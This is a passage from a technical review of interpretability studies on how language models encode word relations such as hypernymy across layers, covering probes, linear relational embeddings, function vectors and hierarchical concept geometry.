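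Diera and Scherp tested the swap at each relation's best layer:

| Pairs | Correct answer after the swap | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Hyponymy | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.81 |
| Hyponymy | Hypernymy | 0.67 → 0.43 | 0.74 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.65 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

Accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy and by 0.24 to 0.29 for hyponymy. Diera and Scherp infer that models capture generalisation from specific words to broader ones more easily, and that they represent the direction of the hierarchy in a biased way.

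A bias in the probe could also explain this result. After the swap, the correct answer is "hyponymy" for the hypernym pairs and "hypernymy" for the hyponym pairs. A probe that tended to predict "hyponymy" for unfamiliar pairs would do well on the first set and badly on the second, even if the model encoded both directions equally well. Such a bias is plausible because hyponymy was the easier class in all three models in the main experiment. Counting how often the probe predicts each class for the swapped pairs would test for it.

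It's also unclear which direction is more robust, because Diera and Scherp's examples are inconsistent about which word of a hypernym pair comes first. The order doesn't affect the sizes of the drops, but the claim about upward generalisation holds only if the specific word comes first.

Hypernymy on Llama starts from 0.88 in the swap test, although its best layer reached only 0.75 in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the probe had fewer wrong answers to choose from, since the swap test used only hypernyms, hyponyms and unrelated pairs. Diera and Scherp also report that the best layer often differed between the original and the swapped pairs, and take this as a sign that direction is spread unevenly over the network. But chance could also produce this result, because their best layers are so unstable.

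### Nouns from separate sentences

Cao and colleagues took each word from a different sentence and obtained far lower scores for WordNet relations on the same Llama model. Their words were nouns from running text, with senses marked by human annotators. They also tested ModernBERT, which, like BERT, fills in masked words, and LLaDA, a diffusion model. Both models have access to the words on both sides.

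At Llama's last layer, F1 minus the score on random vectors was 0.27 for holonymy, 0.25 for hypernymy, 0.22 for hyponymy, 0.21 for meronymy, 0.15 for antonymy and 0.10 for synonymy. Llama did best of the three on all four relations that have a direction. On antonymy, it did no better than fastText (0.16), a set of fixed word vectors that has no layers and ignores context.

Antonymy was thus the easiest relation in Diera and Scherp's study but one of the hardest in Cao and colleagues'. Much of this difference may come from the amount of data. Cao and colleagues had 137 antonym pairs, counted by sense. They divided the words into four groups, trained on pairs drawn entirely from three of them, and tested on pairs drawn entirely from the fourth. If the division was random, each round had about 77 antonym pairs for training and 9 for testing, compared with 800 and 200 in Diera and Scherp's study.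 Cao and colleagues had about 2,000 hypernym pairs for training and 220 for testing, so a shortage of data can't explain hypernymy's low score in the same way.

Putting both words in one sentence probably makes a difference, because the model can then relate them before the probe is applied. According to Cao and colleagues, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) predicted the distance between two words in WordNet's hierarchy from about twenty dimensions of BERT's space, but the result held only for words in the same sentence.

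Cao and colleagues tested what the probe relied on by removing either the word or its context from the vectors. They removed the word from Llama's input to the probe by using the hidden state of the preceding token instead. They removed the context by making each word attend either only to itself or equally to all the words. Removing the word lowered Llama's hypernymy score by 0.17 on average, while removing the context lowered it by only 0.06. In ModernBERT, removing the context had the larger effect, lowering the score by 0.15, compared with 0.11 for the word.

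For Llama, then, the hypernymy that a probe can decode between words in separate sentences depends largely on which words they are. If the same holds at other depths, the curve for separate words could dip around the middle layers, where *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found word identity hardest to decode. The curve for words in a shared sentence is supposed to rise at those same depths.

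To compare depths, Cao and colleagues divided each model's layers into four bands, from lower to upper, averaged the hidden states within each band, and trained the probe on the averages. They charted the results but stated no numbers and drew no conclusion about where relations are clearest. In Llama, each band covers eight layers, so averaging would flatten much of a sharp peak at one or two layers. If hidden states grow larger with depth, the last layers of each band would also dominate its average.

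### Comparing arrangements without a probe

Training a probe always leaves some doubt about what the probe itself has learned. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no training. It tests whether a model arranges words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", in the same pattern as temperatures in degrees, although the two sets of concepts lie far apart in the model's representation space.

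For each concept, they took the average hidden state over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that don't. They then computed the differences between pairs of concepts in the same set, which they call moves. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Within each set, they measured the angle between every pair of moves, then checked whether moves that are close together among the water words correspond to moves that are close together among the temperatures. The score is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the angles, and it uses no angles between water words and temperatures.

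Moves that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the concepts mean, so even a wrong matching produces some agreement. Cowley and colleagues therefore shuffled the matching thousands of times. In Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model, the shuffled matchings averaged 0.30 to 0.36, and the correct one beat nearly all of them at each of the nine layers tested:

| Layer | Celsius, correlation | Celsius, z-score | Fahrenheit, correlation | Fahrenheit, z-score |
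|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.9 | 0.66 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 5.0 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 5.1 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 4.3 | 0.59 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 4.9 |

The z-score measures how far the correct matching stands above the shuffled ones. The raw correlation is strongest at layers 4 and 5, as Cowley and colleagues report, but for Fahrenheit it is almost as high at layer 20. By z-score, the best layers are 10 for Celsius and 20 for Fahrenheit. The remaining tested layers are 1, 2 and 3, so the tests covered the bottom of the model closely, included few layers in the middle, and stopped at layer 20. There is better evidence that the agreement persists across layers than for where it peaks, because Cowley and colleagues also found it at all nine corresponding depths in two much larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B.

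Many of the vectors for single temperatures worked poorly. Adding a good vector to the hidden state should make the model talk about that vector's concept, but at layer 10 only 40% of the Celsius vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. The vectors for the water words scored much higher.

Three metaphors, including argument as war ("attack" and "criticise", "retreat" and "back down"), also gave agreement at all four layers tested in Gemma, although the result for ideas as food was no longer significant at layer 10 after Cowley and colleagues dropped one pair with a vector that didn't work. They also matched five professions role by role (doctor with lawyer, patient with client), but only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions beat their shuffled versions. They suspect that the professions are too close together for the method, since their vectors are nearly as similar across professions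 as within one.

These results show that a pattern of relations between words can be present at the bottom of a model and still be there most of the way up. The pattern doesn't depend on a single direction, since corresponding moves for water and temperature were almost at right angles. None of these results test hypernymy directly.

### Why the peaks differ

The studies differ widely on which depth is best. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that lexical semantics in Llama 2 peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32. However, their task was to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, which doesn't require knowing how different words are related.

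Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because the studies compare different things. A left-to-right model can combine words only if they are in the same sentence, and doing so takes attention and hence some depth. This could explain a middle peak for Diera and Scherp's sentences. Cowley and colleagues averaged over whole passages about one concept at a time, so their method can pick up structure already present in the vectors of individual words, and they found plenty of it at layer 0.

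Changing the score can move the peak, even in the same model. Tenney and colleagues got earlier depths from gains than from weights in the same BERT, and Cowley and colleagues' Fahrenheit peak moves from layer 4 to layer 20 when the z-score replaces the correlation. Most of these curves are also so flat that small errors can change which layer scores highest.

According to the same technical manual, Skean and colleagues (2025) found that the training objective determines whether a model's most useful representations are concentrated in the middle layers or spread more evenly. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) finds that models also differ greatly in how many of a layer's top guesses for the next token are real words. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the share starts high but falls sharply in layers 6 to 8, where rare character sequences and punctuation replace the words. Pythia and GPT-2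 follow quite different curves.

A researcher could remove most of these differences by running the same WordNet pairs through Llama 3.1 8B twice, once with both words in one sentence and once with each word in its own, and applying the same probe at every layer. If accuracy rose in the middle layers only when the words shared a sentence, the rise would come from the model combining the two words. If accuracy rose similarly in both cases, the rise would more likely come from changes in the vectors of the individual words.

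## From which layers can the related word be computed?

The probes discussed so far received both words and classified the relation between them. A model completing "A beagle is a kind of" receives one word and has to produce the other. To locate this step, researchers take the hidden state at "beagle" after a given layer and test whether a simple map can turn it into the model's answer.

### From subject to answer

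*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how models recall facts. As *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes to its hidden state. For "beagle", these might include being a dog, hunting hares and having long ears. This step depends largely on the subject's name and not on the words before it. Information about the requested relation then moves to the last token, here "of", where attention heads extract the matching attribute from the subject.

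*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) adds rough depths from earlier work. By about halfway through the layers, the subject's state contains everything the model needs to answer. At the last token, the answer is readable well before the final layer. On this account, "dog" is present at "beagle" in the early and middle layers and at "of" only later, so anyone claiming that a particular layer holds the fact also has to name the token.

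If the model splits the subject into several tokens, researchers use the hidden state at the last one, by which point the model has processed the whole name. This doesn't guarantee that the model has identified the right subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, Rohweder and colleagues found that the hidden state pointed to "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which they trace to a rabbi named Henry Sobel.

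### How the model represents the requested relation

The state at "beagle" can't by itself determine the answer, because the model also has to represent which relation the prompt specifies. The most studied candidate for this representation is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. They used prompts that show a relation through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →".

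*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes how to compute a function vector. Researchers first average each attention head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the relation, and run the model with one head's output fixed at its average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. A few heads score highly across tasks, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. Adding it to the hidden state at the end of a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

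*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) locates these heads in the middle layers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted the vectors at different tokens and found that they tended to work only when taken from the colons just before an answer. The method did not work on Gemma 3 models, possibly because their hidden states grow so much with depth that the added vector is too small to have an effect.

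Studies disagree somewhat about how general function vectors are. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes them as robust across variations of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. They tested seven relations, including one from a word to its category (apple → fruit), in four Llama and Qwen models.

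They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format, and summed those heads' outputs into what they call concept vectors. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty →". Without intervention, the model gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. This is what adding an antonym vector did:

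| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | beginnings of French words, +31 and +27 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The two sets of heads lie at similar depths but hardly overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, only one head is in the top 20 of both sets. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identified another set of heads that represent the task in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. These are also largely distinct from the function-vector heads.

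So several groups of heads carry information about the requested relation, but this does not yet show that they have the same function. When Opiełka and colleagues transferred head outputs from one format to another, the function-vector heads again had the largest effects on the answer, and the concept-vector heads did not have unusually large effects. But the researchers replaced one head at a time, which would miss any heads that can substitute for each other.

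### Deriving the linear map

Hernandez and colleagues asked how the model gets from the enriched subject to the answer. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some layer, and let o be the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt, which the model converts into its prediction. For a fixed relation, the remaining layers compute some function o = F(s). This function is nonlinear, but near a sample subject s₁ it has a first-order approximation:

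F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁) = J₁s + [F(s₁) − J₁s₁]

J₁ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each coordinate of o for a small change in each coordinate of s. If F is close to linear for this relation, the Jacobian and the term in brackets should be similar for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged both over eight sample subjects:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

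o ≈ βWs + b

This is the linear relational embedding (LRE). W alone underestimates how much o changes between subjects, which they attribute to the model's normalisation steps. The factor β corrects for this. For "object superclass", the relation in their data closest to hypernymy, the true change was about three times as large as W predicted. They set β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Because W and b come from the model's derivatives and outputs, an LRE needs no separately trained classifier, but the researcher still chooses which layer to use.

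Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that the coordinates of o are the scores for "dog" and "tree". The sample subjects are "poodle" and "oak", and β is 1.

- For "poodle", s = (2, 0) and F(s) = (3, 1). The Jacobian leaves both coordinates unchanged, so the bracketed term is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1).
- For "oak", s = (0, 2) and F(s) = (1, 4). The Jacobian doubles the second coordinate, so the bracketed term is (1, 4) − (0, 4) = (1, 0).

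On average, W multiplies the second coordinate by 1.5 and leaves the first alone, and b = (1, 0.5). Applied to three new subjects, the LRE gives:

| Subject | s | Ws + b | LRE's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | (1.8, 0.4) | (2.8, 1.1) | dog | dog |
| elm | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.5, 2.0) | tree | tree |
| dogwood | (1.5, 1.0) | (2.5, 2.0) | dog | tree |

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's, here two out of three. It covers only the first token of the answer, and a match counts even if the model's answer is wrong.

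Causality tests whether the map also works in reverse. To make the model call a beagle a tree, the researcher subtracts the model's output for "beagle" from its output for "elm", which gives, say, (−1.5, 1.5), and applies the inverse of W. Adding the result, (−1.5, 1.0), to the subject's state moves "beagle" from (1.8, 0.4) to (0.3, 1.4). The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the new state, and the edit succeeds if the model ranks "tree" first. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues inverted only the strongest components of W, because the weak ones mostly add noise.

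### The band of workable layers

Hernandez and colleagues fitted LREs for 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. It was much lower when they applied the same method to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it. For some relations, the map failed at every layer. For example, faithfulness never exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named dozens of them correctly.

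For the relation "plays the sport of", the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 (about 0.26 to 0.63 of the model's depth), and then faithfulness collapsed. For other relations, faithfulness also rose up to some layer and then fell. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this could be a "mode switch". A hidden state has to describe the current word and also help predict the next one, and at some depth the model may erase the first kind of information to make room for the second. In support of this, they found that faithfulness kept rising in the later layers when they removed the relation from the prompt, leaving lines such as "Roger Federer tennis" and then "Lionel Messi", so that the answer came directly after the subject.

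The architecture alone could produce both results. In the shortened prompt, the model predicts the answer at the subject's last token, so s and o are earlier and later states of the same token. The later the layer s is taken from, the less F has left to compute, and after the last layer s and o are identical. In the full prompt, s can influence o only through attention heads in later layers. No such heads remain after the last layer, so the Jacobian is zero there and the LRE gives the same answer for every subject. Faithfulness must therefore collapse at some layer, even if the subject's state contains the sport at every layer. It may collapse after layer 17 only because the model has finished copying the sport from the subject by then.

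The edits also stopped working, at even lower layers than the LRE's predictions did, and so did the cruder method of replacing the subject's whole state with another subject's. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that by those layers, attention had already passed information about the original subject to other tokens.

A probe trained to predict the answer directly from the subject's state doesn't depend on whether later layers still use that state. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained such probes on every layer of five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, peaking at roughly 50 to 80% of the model's depth. On facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database, accuracy peaked at about 75% of depth in all three models tested and was only slightly lower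 at the last layer. If these models erased the subject's attributes after the middle layers, accuracy should have fallen sharply. GPT-J may behave differently, but the results make erasure a less likely explanation.

The lower end of the band is less clear. For facts about people, Ravfogel and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank of 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. This measure scores each correct answer 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and so on, then averages the scores. The embedding at the last token of a name often reflects only part of a surname, but a surname can be a good clue to where someone was born. Early success may therefore come from facts that can be guessed from the name rather than from any lookup.

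Ravfogel and colleagues also explain why a model might collect a subject's attributes in one vector. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts about N subjects and R relations if each subject's embedding is a sum of its attributes and a small MLP selects the requested one. The number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to R log N. They then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects with 16 relations each. Trained embeddings with 128 dimensions were enough, whereas frozen random embeddings needed 512. When the researchers built new facts into the embeddings, the MLP retrieved many of them without retraining. In pretrained models, however, they showed only that the attributes can be decoded, not that the models retrieve them in this way.

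### Why the map works for some relations and not others

Rohweder and colleagues found that LREs for OLMo-3-7B matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They tested six layers per relation. Layer 17, roughly halfway up the model, was best for 15 of 28 relations, and the best layers for the rest ranged from 5 to 23. The match rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored. The rate for capitals is also imprecise because the dataset has only 24 countries.

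They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for", averaged Jacobians over other subjects of the same type, and used the result to convert the subject's state at layer 17 into a ranking of possible next tokens. The higher this method ranked the model's eventual answer, the more faithful the relation's LRE tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, feeding the subject's state directly into the model's output layer predicted faithfulness better than this method did.

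Rohweder and colleagues conclude that an LRE works when the subject's state already favours the answer before the prompt specifies any relation. The number of possible answers also matters. LREs did better than predicted at identifying the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, and worse at naming fathers and chief executives, where nearly every subject has a different answer.

All 28 relations have named subjects such as people, countries and companies. They don't include "object superclass" or relations between common words, such as antonymy. If the explanation carries over, "dog" should be easy to obtain from "beagle", since it is probably the first thing a text would mention about beagles. "Animal" might be harder to obtain from "dog". An LRE for categories could also score well just because there are few categories to choose from.

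In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested relations between common words in GPT-J, taking the subject's state only from layers 3 to 9.

| Relations | Full LRE (βWs + b) | W alone |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals | 95% | 90% |
| Word meanings and encyclopedic facts | 61% | 40% |

Some answers that depend on meaning can therefore already be decoded in the first third of the model. But the constant b, which is the same for every subject, contributes much more to these answers than to word forms. It can raise the scores of all plausible answers at once, such as all colours, so that Ws only has to determine which of them scores highest.

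Rohweder and colleagues separated these roles by exchanging parts of the LREs for two relations. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the LRE for capitals named the right city for 12 of them. When they replaced its Ws term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals, although b alone named none. The relation therefore seems to be encoded mainly in b, while Ws supplies information about the subject that either relation can use.

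Even if an LRE works at a layer, the layer may not encode that particular relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the LRE for each of 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. Some LREs scored above 70% on a relation they were not made for. For example, those for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were partly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that LREs extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than individual relations. Likewise, an LRE that maps "beagle" to "dog" may extract a general category that would also complete "A beagle looks like a".

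They also compressed all 47 maps, with about 788 million parameters in total, into a network with fewer than a million. This network matched the correct answers better than the original LREs, but it had been trained on those answers. On unseen subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, compressed maps averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

### Changing the question

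Which layers work also depends on the kind of question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied properties of whole sentences: tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity. They recorded the hidden state after the model had read a sentence without any question. They then trained a linear classifier to reproduce the probabilities the model gives to a few possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future", when asked about that sentence. The classifier has the same form as Diera and Scherp's probe, but its targets are the model's answers, whether right or wrong. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B was poor at recognising subjective statements, but the classifier could approximately predict its mistakes from the middle layers.

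In Llama and Gemma 2 2B, surface features became decodable in early layers, and more abstract properties were most decodable in middle layers. Rephrasing the question, for example by asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", had varied effects on the results. Hernandez and colleagues had found almost no effect from rephrasing. Their LREs for capitals scored between 84% and 87% with four different prompts. But their prompts kept the same possible answers, whereas Valer and colleagues' example changes the answers too. Neither study tested different phrasings of hypernymy, such as "is a kind of" and "is a type of".

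### One write or many

As with probes, a single early write that persists in the residual stream could make a relation decodable at every layer from 7 to 17, so decodability across this range doesn't show that the relation is stored redundantly in eleven layers. The LREs at neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, because the hidden states they start from are mostly sums of the same contributions.

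A working LRE also doesn't show that the model is using the information. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while an LRE applied to the last mention of the subject did so in 54%.

Successful edits don't show whether one layer or several write the answer. At each relation's best layer, edits changed GPT-J's answer to the intended one 81% of the time on average, so the later layers did not usually restore the original. But an edited state is also the input to every later MLP at that token. If an edit at layer 7 makes "beagle" resemble "elm", and the MLPs in layers 8 to 17 each look up the category again, they will all retrieve "tree" and the edit will still succeed.

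## How is category membership laid out, and does the layout change with depth?

A beagle is a dog, a mammal and an animal. The linear maps discussed so far treat these as separate answers, but the classes are nested, and a model could use that. If its vector for "mammal" were its vector for "animal" plus something extra, whatever the model does with animals would also work for mammals. The best-known evidence for such a layout comes from the vectors a model uses to choose its next token, after the last layer. There is much less evidence about the layers themselves.

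### Directions, regions and subspaces

A category can be represented as a direction in the space of hidden states. To test whether a word denotes an animal, a researcher checks whether the dot product a · h is large, where h is the word's hidden state and a is a fixed vector. The weights of a linear probe are a direction of this kind.

A class can also be a region in which its members lie close together. Separating it from other classes may take more than one flat boundary, because they can lie on several sides of it. Cao and colleagues think of relations in this way. They hypothesize that the hypernyms of a given word lie in one region and its hyponyms in another, with a flat boundary between them. Alternatively, each relation could be a single direction. According to Cao and colleagues, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked for a meronymy direction in the embedding and output vectors of Llama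 2 7B and found one only within particular categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

A subspace contains everything that can be reached by combining a set of directions. If mammals, birds and fish differ only within a two-dimensional subspace, a probe for these classes can ignore the other 4,094 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Regions, directions and subspaces can all describe the same layout, since each class may fill its own region, the steps between regions are directions, and those directions together span a subspace.

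### The step from a class to its subclass

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what a hierarchy should look like in a model's output vectors (also called unembeddings), one for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its output vector with the final hidden state, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

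Park and colleagues define a class vector by its effect. Adding the "animal" vector to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour mammals over birds, or English over French. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word a dot product of zero. An invented example in three dimensions has an animal vector of (2, 0, 0) and a mammal vector of (2, 1, 0):

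| Word | Output vector | Change in score after adding "animal" | Change in score after adding "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | +4 | +5 |
| eagle | (2, −4, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector makes "dog" and "eagle" each about 55 times as likely relative to "oak", without changing the odds between them. Adding the mammal vector makes only "dog" more likely.

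The step from animal to mammal is (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0). Its dot product with the animal vector is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0, so the two are perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any class and subclass that have such vectors. Intuitively, a push towards animals in general shouldn't also be a push towards one kind of animal. The step between two subclasses must also be perpendicular to the parent vector. With a bird vector of (2, 0, 1), the step from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1), and its dot product with the animal vector is again zero. Sibling classes form the corners of a shape that Park and colleagues call a polytope, such as a triangle for three classes.

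They tested this on 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet in Gemma 2B, an early small Google model. Results were much the same in Llama 3 8B. They estimated each noun class's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. These held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0, as the theory predicts. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out members' scores fell to about 0, so the estimated vectors capture something that the members of a class share.

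They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the final hidden state. On average, this moved the log-odds between a plant word and an animal word by 5.13, and those between a mammal and a reptile by only −0.06. Individual mammal–reptile pairs shifted in no consistent direction, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Because this edit comes after the last layer, its effect on the log-odds depends only on the output vectors and is the same for every prompt.

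### Would any grouping do?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that perpendicular steps and polytopes turn up almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Part of their objection is to whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the tokens' vectors perpendicular to each other, and then every invented hierarchy satisfies the theorem.

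Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with letters, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is also a "lant". If the three letters have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the blegg vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the lant vector, (1, 0, 0), gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The dot product of this difference and the blegg vector is zero, even though the classes are meaningless.

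Gemma 2B has about 256,000 token vectors in only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on groups of emotion words and on nonsense groups, such as one with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both gave similar plots. The words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to be negative. Even random, untrained output vectors produced the same geometry.

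The tendency of random vectors to be nearly perpendicular does not fully explain why the step from a parent vector p to a child vector c has a cosine near zero with p. If c and p were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the step c − p would contain all of −p, and its cosine with p would be about −0.71. The cosine is zero only when c's component along p equals p. Park and colleagues did find cosines far from zero when they replaced each class's parent with a random class.

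Nesting explains more, because the words used to estimate "mammal" are also used to estimate "animal", so the two vectors overlap whatever the words mean. A reader commenting on the critique raised this problem for both the original plots and the nonsense ones. Park and colleagues' control supports this, as the steps stayed perpendicular to the parents when they shuffled the output vectors. They then broke the nesting by choosing a separate random 70% of the words for each class. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to roughly −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

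The real vectors for sibling classes such as "mammal" and "bird" also point in similar directions, as they should if both contain "animal", while shuffled vectors for siblings are nearly perpendicular. The critique is right that perpendicular steps and polytopes are weak evidence by themselves, but the held-out words, the sibling similarities and the test with separate samples are better evidence that output vectors reflect WordNet's classes.

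### A layout that word statistics can produce

Even if the layout is real, the model may have no special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to which words appear near each other in text. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", for example. They measure the association between words i and j as

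M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. On average, M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart use the fitted curve 1.967e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps.

The tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Filling a seven-by-seven table with values from the curve and extracting its principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation, gives this order:

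| Pattern | Eigenvalue (strength) |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 3.47 |
| Animals against plants | 2.71 |
| Birds against fish | 1.80 |
| Flowers against trees | 1.80 |

The broad split is stronger because it involves more words. Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular binary tree, the main splits are ordered from coarse to fine, as long as association is positive and falls with distance.

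Nava and Wyart found the pattern both in word2vec embeddings, which are fixed word vectors derived from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. On many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. They also ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built only from the fitted curve, and the steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent. Near-perpendicular steps are therefore not evidence that the model processes hierarchies in a special way. The theory doesn't yet cover how transformers learn, and they excluded candidate words with more than one sense.

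The components of a single set of vectors are ordered from coarse to fine distinctions. We can't infer from this order whether the model separates animals from plants at layer 5 before it separates birds from fish at layer 10.

### Why angles are harder to interpret inside the model

Park and colleagues state that their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they call the geometry of the internal layers an open question. The difficulty is that a model's predictions depend on dot products between the final hidden state and the output vectors, not on the angles between class vectors. If one stretches or skews the space of hidden states and adjusts the output vectors to compensate, every prediction stays the same.

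In two dimensions, for example, if the animal vector is (2, 0) and the step to mammal is (0, 1), their dot product is 0, so they are perpendicular. Adding each vector's second coordinate to its first leaves the animal vector unchanged but turns the step into (1, 1). The dot product is then 2, and the vectors are no longer perpendicular. Whitening uses the spread of the output vectors to select one version of the space. A hidden state at layer 12 is not directly linked to the output vectors, because later layers come in between, so a researcher would need another reason to prefer one version.

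In Gemma 2B, the finding also applies to the input embeddings, because the model uses the same table of vectors for input and output. Single-token words therefore enter the first layer with this layout already in place, at least after whitening. The same conclusion doesn't follow for Llama 3 8B, which has separate tables.

### Maps from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers and included names that take several tokens. They used five hierarchies: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. For example, Cairo belongs to Egypt, then Northern Africa, then Africa, and Lionel Messi is a soccer player and hence an athlete. For each of four models, they kept only the relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question, so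 the scores measure how the model represents relations it knows rather than how much it knows.

For each level of each hierarchy, they fitted an LRE, the averaged linear approximation described earlier, from the child's hidden state at one layer to the parent's at a later layer. Each map used eight examples. They then ran the map backwards, from a parent's hidden state o to a direction among the children:

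v = average of W⁺(o − b), scaled to length 1

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest components. The direction for a parent such as Japan should point towards the hidden states of its children, in this case Japanese cities. The method assigned each new child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

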